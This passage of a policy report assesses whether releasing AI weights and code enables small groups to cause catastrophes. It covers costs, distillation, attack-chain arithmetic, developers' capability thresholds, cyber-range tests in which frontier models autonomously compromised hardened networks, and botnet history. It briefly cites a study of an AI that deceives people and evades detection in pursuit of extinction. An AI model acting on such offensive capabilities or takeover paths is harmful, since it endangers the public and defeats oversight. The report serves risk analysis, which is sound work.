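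Cost is therefore little obstacle to a group with modest savings that wants to use a leading open-weight model, though it does limit the scale of that use. Running a thousand copies of K3 in parallel for months would take far more hardware than one machine. Publishing the weights does not supply that hardware, and leading developers will still be able to run many more copies than any small group.

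The agent framework is hardly an obstacle, and at least one attacker has already combined a DeepSeek model with an open one.

### When the code is enough

The top row of the cost table shows why code should not be treated as harmless. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put AlphaFold's training at 10²⁰ operations, a thousand times less than OpenAI's GPT-3 needed in the same year. They think biological design tools of this kind could play a crucial part in the development of bioweapons. Even if a less skilled team used its hardware ten times less efficiently, the training would cost about 2,000 dollars. Withholding the weights of a model this small achieves almost nothing if the developer publishes the code and points to public data.

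Data can still be a barrier. AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring and placed in public databases. A specialised model that depends on unpublished measurements would be much harder to copy, even if computing were cheap. For such models, publishing the dataset may matter more than publishing the code or the weights.

A developer who publishes only code or a training method may also in effect be releasing a more capable model, if the method can be applied to weights that are already public. In early 2025 a team from Stanford University and other institutions took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on just 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven accelerator-hours, which would cost around 20 dollars today. In Epoch AI's data, the model's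 score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 47 to about 60 per cent. The team had to choose good examples, and most of the ability was presumably present in the original weights. But once such a recipe is public, anyone with those weights can repeat the training at a similar cost.

### How falling costs widen access

All these prices change over time. Pilz and colleagues describe the change with a simple model. Spending i buys an amount of computing b, which depends on the price of hardware, and computing b produces a level of performance p, which depends on the quality of the training methods:

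b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Cheaper hardware and better methods have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys higher performance, so those who were already spending the most can surpass their earlier results.

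Pilz and colleagues illustrate the combined result with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual that all want some "Capability X". The large developer reaches it first. Later improvements bring it within the company's budget and eventually the individual's, but by then the large developer is well ahead. It can keep its lead indefinitely unless performance reaches a point where further gains make no practical difference.

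For someone planning an attack, the access effect matters more. If Capability X is enough to carry out the attack, the attacker doesn't need the better model that a company has elsewhere. The performance effect helps only if defenders can use that better model to counteract the weaker one. According to the paper, this should work fairly well in computer security, where defenders can use the leader's model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. It should work less well in biology, because even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

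Once weights are published, an individual no longer has to wait until training becomes affordable, because the large developer has already paid for it. On this view, the release adds to the risk through the access people gain between the day of release and the day they could have obtained the same capability some other way.

The performance effect has been strong since 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at an annual rate of close to 40 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 433 million in all of 2023. The access effect has been less steady. Epoch AI estimates that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but in 2026 demand pushed up rental prices for accelerators. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that these prices had risen since January by 35 per cent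 for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200.

Better methods have roughly offset the rise in B200 rents. Moonshot AI says K3's design gives it about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, released a year earlier, which would slightly more than make up for the higher rents. So the access effect doesn't depend on cheap hardware, but a hardware shortage can slow it considerably.

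### From rented machines to personal computers

Running a model on one's own computer avoids rent and leaves no hosting company with a record of the customer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing less than 2,500 dollars, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, could run models as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

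Epoch AI's list of work on open models, which runs to October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. But Epoch AI has updated its estimate for open-weight models of any size, which trail closed ones by about four months on average, though most people would have to rent the hardware for the largest. Some evidence suggests that models that run on personal computers have kept up too. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face article, reports that the best open-weight model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro scored 10 on one general index of ability in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives scores of 57.1 for K3 and 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 on a recent version of the index. The laptop figure is probably a little generous, because the model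 has to be heavily compressed to fit, which usually reduces a model's ability somewhat.

Claims that leading open-weight models run on ordinary computers deserve some suspicion. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, writes that anyone can run GLM-5.2 on "consumer-grade hardware", but that model has 744 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 370 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A hobbyist might get it to run by moving parts of the model in and out of slower memory, but it would probably be too slow for an agent that has to take thousands of steps. People with ordinary computers can run smaller models that come close to last year's best, but running this year's best requires expensive equipment or a hosting service.

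### Leaks, theft, rediscovery and distillation

A component can spread even if its developer decides not to publish it. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Within days, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop.

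Once the weights leaked, almost anybody could use the code Meta had published, which almost nobody outside the company could do before. The leak is weaker evidence about models that a company keeps entirely to itself, because Meta had sent the weights to many people outside its control, any of whom could pass them on. A closed developer has to guard only its own systems and staff.

Those can fail too. Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups will try to break into leading developers and steal weights. Theft by a state would be serious, but unlike publication, it would give the model to only one more organisation, which would have good reason to keep something so valuable to itself. The model would spread further if that state lost control of it or chose to pass it on.

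Methods are harder to contain than weights because other people can work them out. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Such knowledge still spreads when staff change employers, and separate teams can arrive at the same idea independently. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, yet Z.ai's models have stayed within months of the leaders.

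Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Shortly after the LLaMA leak, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to turn the smallest LLaMA into Alpaca, a usable assistant, for less than $600. The 1,000 examples in the later Stanford work on Qwen also came from a stronger model, one of Google's.

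In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. He believes it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants governments to act against large-scale distillation, so it has an interest in emphasising the effect of distillation. Nobody outside these developers knows how much of their progress comes from it.

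Distilling a closed model, which means training another model on its outputs, is less useful to a small group with murderous aims than to a rival company. The group would have to ask it many dangerous questions, and the developer can refuse to answer and close the account. An open-weight model lacks this protection, so publishing a very large one can lead to smaller models with some of its abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek used outputs from its own model R1 to train a version of Qwen2.5-32B. That version fits on a gaming graphics card once compressed. It scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own version.

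### What no release supplies

None of these routes provides materials, equipment, practical skill or access to targets. A published model can provide advice on all of these, and an agent can search for and write to suppliers, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the physical work.

A release supplies some of the secrecy an attacker needs. A private copy hides the attacker from the developer but not from anyone else. Renting accelerators leaves payment records. Purchases, travel and conversations can attract attention, as they could before AI.

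How much the missing components matter depends on the kind of attack. Software can do almost all the work of breaking into a computer network. The attacker needs no special materials, and the only equipment is the rented machine that runs the model. Many targets are connected to the internet. The attacker can also install a copy of the target's software and practise on it repeatedly, at little cost and in secret. An agent can check at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. For some break-ins, the weights, a free framework and a few hundred dollars may therefore be nearly all the attacker needs. Access is still an obstacle when the target is cut off from the internet, as some industrial control systems are, and an attacker would have to do much more than break in to kill large numbers of people.

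In biology, an attacker needs much more than the model's output. They have to acquire materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, find a laboratory, and do delicate work without contamination or infection. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. An experiment can take weeks, and even an expert often can't tell why it failed. Each repetition takes time and money and adds to the risk of an accident or an arrest. The attacker also has no harmless way to find out whether a pathogen would spread among people.

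These obstacles could weaken. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. If he is right that the materials are easy to get, the main remaining obstacles would be equipment and practical skill. A model that can watch laboratory work through a camera and correct mistakes might replace some of that skill. Companies that run experiments for customers might replace some of the equipment, provided they didn't ask what the work was for.

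He also points out that defence in biology is slow. Developing, producing and distributing a vaccine takes years in the best case, whereas a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, though its customers may take much longer to install the fix. If the physical obstacles facing an attacker disappeared, the world might have no other protection ready in time.

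## How much capability would be enough for a catastrophe?

How capable an AI model must be to enable a catastrophe depends on who is using it, how well the target is defended, and how much harm the group intends. A model that adds nothing to what a professor of virology can do might greatly help a group of students. A model that can break into one company's network may fail to break into a better-defended one. Help that would enable a group to attack a city could still be far too little for it to cause a global catastrophe.

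### What the attackers already have

Developers' safety policies tend to describe attackers with words like "expert" or "well-resourced". In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that a test of a model's dangerous abilities is hard to interpret unless the testers say what kind of attacker they are assuming. Zhang profiles attackers by six attributes: skill with AI models, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure (laboratories, computers and other assets they can already use), money, and time. Each profile assigns one of four or five tiers to each attribute.

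One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone. This person has several months and access to a shared university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. A model that explains microbiology would hardly help them, but one that planned the work and solved practical problems might. Another example is a group of five criminals who want money within a week. They are good with AI tools and have at least $50,000, but they know little about their targets, so they would gain most from a model that fills in that knowledge. By testing what a model knows, its developer would learn something about how much it could help the criminals, but very little about how much it could help the researcher.

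Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than 50,000 dollars. That wouldn't pay for a month of running Kimi K3 on rented machines, so a cell with that budget would probably have to buy its AI by the token. In today's money, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about 900,000 dollars and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about 69 million. A large budget doesn't guarantee a large attack, since Aum spent more than seventy times as much as the hijackers and killed far fewer people.

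Past attackers also seldom planned for very long. In a set of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, at least half of the plots took no more than about three months from first preparation to attack, and 98 per cent took less than three years. Almost all of these attackers would therefore be unlikely to pursue a weapon that needs five years of work. If AI reduced the five years to six months, many more people would be patient enough to pursue it, even if every task involved was already possible without AI.

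### An attack as a chain of steps

The attributes matter because an attack consists of many tasks and a group must complete all of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of N steps leading from the intention to the event. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first step, p₂ the chance of passing the next one, and so on, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N.

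Researchers wanted to know whether the greater danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few actors with many. They assumed that an actor's chance of succeeding at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero for the weakest to almost one for the strongest. They also assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose one strong actor has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance, and every actor tries once.

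| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, one strong actor | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10 |

A successful attack would almost certainly come from the strong actor if it required six steps, but from one of the weak actors if it required three. *Who Should We Fear More* likewise concludes, more generally, that a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator of a biological attack, but that low-powered actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls. An AI system that carried out whole steps would reduce the number left to the attacker, and publishing the system would make it available to everyone, including the weak actors.

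In practice, the steps are not equally hard, so the hardest one limits an attacker most. In a reply, Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson themselves acknowledged that their conclusion about who is most dangerous might not hold if one step were much harder than the rest.

In an example that again uses invented probabilities, a small group must complete four steps: plan the attack, obtain materials, make the weapon and release it. The group is poor at planning, fair at obtaining materials and at release, and very poor at the laboratory work.

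| Step | Without AI | AI nearly solves planning | AI doubles every chance | AI triples every chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Materials | 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Production | 2% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Release | 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Whole attack | 0.018% | 0.16% | 0.29% | 1.5% |
| Roughly | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 70 |

The second column of figures shows the group's chance when AI has removed the obstacle that people discuss most, lack of knowledge. The chance has risen ninefold but is still about 1 in 620, because 49 out of 50 groups would fail at production however much they knew. However good the model's advice on the other steps, the overall chance can't exceed 2 per cent unless more groups can succeed at production in the laboratory.

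The last two columns are more worrying. Doubling the chance of success at each of four steps multiplies the overall chance by 2⁴, or 16, a larger increase than nearly perfect planning produced. Tripling it multiplies the overall chance by 81. In the last column the group still fails at production 94 times out of 100, and a tester who looked only at that step might well report that the model made little difference. Yet if ten such groups tried each year, the chance of at least one success per year would be about 14 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent without AI.

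Attackers may also be able to try again. With r independent tries at a step, the chance of passing it becomes 1 − (1 − p)^r. For the production step, fifty tries would raise 2 per cent to 64 per cent. Fifty tries are far more realistic in a cyber attack than in a laboratory, and the formula overstates the chances of a group that keeps failing for the same reason. Zhang points out that testers make an assumption about how many times an attacker can try whenever they choose how many tries to give a model. A hundred tries represent a richer or more patient attacker than five.

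Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND, says the risk of the whole pathway from information to release is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Nobody has measured the probabilities in a table like the one above for any real weapon.

By the same arithmetic, defenders who halve an attacker's chance of success at each of four steps cut the overall chance to a sixteenth of what it was. Guerra recommends "friction along the entire pathway": restricted access to dangerous information, screening of DNA orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly and identify the attacker. The amount of AI help needed for a catastrophe may therefore be greater in countries with these measures.

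### The thresholds developers use

Several developers have written down capability thresholds for their own models. The fullest definitions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI will release it only with strong safeguards. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI promises to halt its development until it has specified adequate protections.

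Anthropic distinguishes between known and novel weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind descriptions of attackers in the table come from Zhang, who collected the wording of twelve companies' policies.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would enable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
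| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process of making one |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Anyone wanting to attack on a larger scale | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Anyone able to state a goal | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish |
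| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals and small teams with, for example, undergraduate science degrees | Known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | New chemical or biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Serious additional harm with such weapons |
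| Google DeepMind, cyber | The policy mentions well-resourced states | Serious additional harm from cyber attacks |

OpenAI and Anthropic both divide dangerous biological capability into two basic levels. At the lower level, a model could help an ordinary science graduate make a weapon that experts already know how to make. At the higher level, it could help experts make something new. The lower level matters more for the number of attackers, and the higher one for how much damage an attack could do.

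OpenAI measures the High level in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a model can cross it even if someone else has already published a model that gives the same help. The threshold measures danger in absolute terms and does not show how much risk one more release would add.

Google DeepMind judges that the actors who would gain the most help with weapons from a model are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as a cybercrime syndicate, so it need not design its security around them. This reasoning is sensible for a closed model, but it doesn't apply to a published one, which those actors can get without stealing it.

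All these thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses companies' risk management, scored twelve such policies against standards from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reports that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The start-up Magic was unusually specific. Its policy considers a talented undergraduate who, with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major publishers of open weights, have largely said nothing in public about which attackers they have in mind.

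### Where current models stand

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. The model scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 recent serious flaws in a browser component, and it found and used two others that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections. It released the model on 3 September, at first restricting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

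*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model's success rate on attacks against real software and hardware was 63 per cent for easy challenges, 30 per cent for medium ones and 39 per cent for hard ones. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates between 14 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Both results can be right, because OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems without specifying how many, or how hardened.

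In December, AISI reported stronger evidence from a much harder network called Zero Energy. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had in April become the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from a security company and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network imitates a company doing sensitive research, with three separated parts and many of the protections a careful business would use. Unlike the earlier network, it has no planted route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gave each model the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part and no other guidance.

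| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought their findings supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Nearly all the European plots cost less than $50,000, an amount that would pay for about 300 runs at $168 each.

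However, the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and AISI had disabled one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would still have to get in first, and avoid or outpace any defenders. But AISI also thinks a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human helper could improve the results, so the results are closer to the minimum the models can do than to the maximum.

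Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Both Astra models are closed, but Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable cyber abilities in 2027.

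Biology is harder to judge, because nobody can run the whole attack as a test. In February 2026, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Being unable to rule out a capability is much weaker evidence than a demonstration of it, such as OpenAI's demonstration of Astra attacking real software.

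### From a crossed threshold to a global catastrophe

These thresholds are far below the larger catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 8,000 people would meet that definition and still be 100,000 times too small to be a global catastrophe. OpenAI's Critical level in biology involves a new agent that could cause "millions of deaths", which is still too small by a factor of a hundred or more.

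For a pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity, the share of people it infects multiplied by the share of those infected who die has to reach 0.1. If it infected half the world, it would have to kill one in five of those infected. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's population. A new pandemic would have to kill about three times that share, even though the world now has antibiotics for secondary infections, intensive care and far faster vaccine development.

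In the chain model, a global catastrophe requires more steps after the release. The pathogen must spread from person to person, remain lethal, and spread faster than quarantine and vaccines can contain it. If the group in the last column of the four-step example had a 1 per cent chance of completing these added steps, its chance of causing a global catastrophe would be about 1 in 7,000, compared with 1 in 70 for releasing the weapon. A model that helps people make a known toxin does not help with these later steps, but one that could design a new pathogen with chosen properties might help with several at once, which is a good reason for developers to treat novel weapons separately.

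OpenAI writes that exploits for all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", through military or industrial systems, but it doesn't say how many people would die. To kill hundreds of millions, a cyber attack would have to interrupt food, water, power or medicine on several continents for months. One published model could, in principle, attack thousands of networks at once, and engineers who might repair one country's grid could not repair every grid at the same time. But operators would disconnect machines, restore backups and run equipment by hand. Power stations and waterworks also use many different systems, so a single flaw would not give access to all of them. An attacker would have to keep causing damage faster than people could repair it until supplies ran out. The Zero Energy test provides no evidence on whether an attacker could do this, because the run ended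 when the model gained control.

### Could a small group cause extinction?

Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors, some of them on islands or in remote settlements.

In the RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the planet's climate. They could not describe a scenario in which AI would definitely be an extinction threat, but they couldn't rule one out. They doubted that nuclear war would kill everyone even if states used all their existing warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. They found extinction by pathogen more plausible, though isolated people might survive. For geoengineering, they considered gases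 that trap heat thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. Someone would have to make these gases on an industrial scale, which would give other people time to notice.

The study is about an AI system that is itself the attacker. It concludes that such a system would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep operating without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. In the small-group case, the attackers supply only the aim. If their attack were succeeding, they would also be dying along with everyone else before the work was finished, so either the first attack would have to be enough or machines would have to complete it. No published model comes with a workforce of machines that can run factories and power stations by themselves.

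A cyber attack has the same problem to a greater degree, because it harms people through computer systems and some people hardly depend on those. The best argument that it could still cause an existential catastrophe is that it might trigger another kind of disaster, for example by feeding false warnings to a nuclear-armed state or by taking over a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. But RAND doubts that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and the harm from taking over a laboratory would depend on the pathogen. A cyber attack on its own seems very unlikely to cause extinction while people can still grow food and repair machines by hand. That could change if society came to depend on automated systems that nobody knew how to replace.

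The other kind of existential catastrophe is a collapse with no recovery, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much destruction would cause one. Humanity has never lost its industry everywhere, so there is no case to learn from, and it is hard to justify confident claims that a given amount of destruction would or would not prevent recovery.

### What forecasters think

Because there is so little direct evidence, some researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent without further advances in AI, and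 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That second estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with safeguards that included keeping such models closed and screening orders for DNA.

Most of the experts expected models to take until after 2030 to reach that level on the Virology Capabilities Test, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. They underestimated how fast AI was improving, which casts doubt on their timing more than on their view of what would follow. The test consists of 322 questions written by virologists about laboratory problems. A high score shows that a model can give good advice, but not that a novice could act on it. The event the experts were asked about is also 8,000 times smaller than a global catastrophe.

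The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question defined a global catastrophe almost as this report does, as the death within five years of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period. The panel estimated the chance of such an event related to AI in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

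| Median expert's probability of an AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

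The panel considered a much smaller event far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public gave 35 per cent. Respondents most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyber attacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate human use of AI as a weapon less often.

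The wave's questions about catastrophe don't address open publication or small groups. The 10 per cent figure covers accidents, wars between states and AI systems that escape control as well as malicious users, so the risk from a small group with a published model can only be part of it. The survey doesn't show how large that part is.

Events will not soon show whether the experts were right, either. If no AI-related global catastrophe happens by 2030, that will barely favour a forecaster who put the risk at 0.08 per cent over one who put it at 1 per cent, since they expected no catastrophe with 99.92 and 99 per cent confidence respectively. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) identify a deeper difficulty: nobody can yet list the events that AI might bring about, let alone give each one a probability, and people tend to infer the worst possible future from the worst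 they have already seen. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. The detail should also restrain pessimists, since a vague disaster can seem more likely than one that has to be explained step by step.

The comparisons within a survey are more useful than its absolute numbers. The same experts, answering the same question, thought rapid progress would make a global catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, and the biology experts thought better models would raise the risk of an epidemic by a similar factor. They may be wrong about both, but their answers show which developments would alarm them.

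## What happened when other dangerous code and knowledge were published?

Attack software and the genetic sequences of deadly viruses have become public before, and what people did with them helps test part of the argument about small groups. The best-documented software case began with three young men in the United States.

### Mirai

Mirai is a program that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, at first by trying common factory-set passwords. The captured devices form a botnet, which one person can command to flood a website with junk traffic until it stops working. Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman built the original in the summer of 2016. All three were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.

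*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, covers the botnet's first seven months. Mirai captured about 64,500 devices in 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. On 21 September it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, 35 times the average attack on that site.

On 30 September Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum. According to court documents reported by Vice, he did this so that he could plausibly deny the code was his if investigators found it on his computers. On 21 October a series of attacks on Dyn, a company that directed web users to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and many other sites, disrupted access to those sites. Because the code was already public, prosecutors did not believe that the three men were responsible, according to WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty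 to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’*. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the attacks to a separate botnet, whose operator was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation's and disrupted the other sites by accident.

"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" reports 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common, though it does not prove that each had a different owner. Newer botnets had overtaken the original Mirai botnet by the middle of October 2016, about two weeks after the release of its source code.

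The people who ran these copies did not need to be very inventive. The botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest by the researchers' measure, yet they saw no sign that its operator had improved the malware over time. Another operator kept adding new passwords, but that botnet was only the 19th largest of 33.

But the damage did not grow in proportion to the number of operators, because all the copies were competing for the same badly protected devices, and Mirai removed rival infections from any device it captured. Operators also attacked one another, and 47 of the 484 control servers were targets. Infections peaked at 600,000 devices in late November, after one variant gained a new way into home routers. By the end of February they had fallen to about 100,000, partly because internet providers fixed or blocked the devices. The researchers counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims in the five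 months from late September. Many of the victims were game servers, but the most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company.

Mirai's code stayed in use for many years after its authors stopped being involved. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) reports more than 116 variants. One descendant, Aisuru, had captured an estimated 300,000 devices by October 2025 and briefly produced 29.6 terabits of traffic a second, nearly fifty times the attack on Krebs's site in 2016. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a security specialist who thought that a company now had to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity to withstand such attacks. Aisuru's strength comes partly from its operators' own work, including their use of flaws that nobody had published, so the 2016 release is not the only cause.

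Governments can't take back published code by shutting down a botnet that uses it. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged the alleged owner of a botnet that rivaled Aisuru, and the remaining botnets soon took over its devices. In March 2026 the American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru and three other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices between them, and some victims had lost tens of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). These botnets caused a lot of crime and expense, but the harm was far short of mass killing.

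### EternalBlue

Unlike Mirai, which amateurs wrote, EternalBlue came from the US National Security Agency. The agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and written EternalBlue as an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it with other stolen tools on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, but many users had not installed it.

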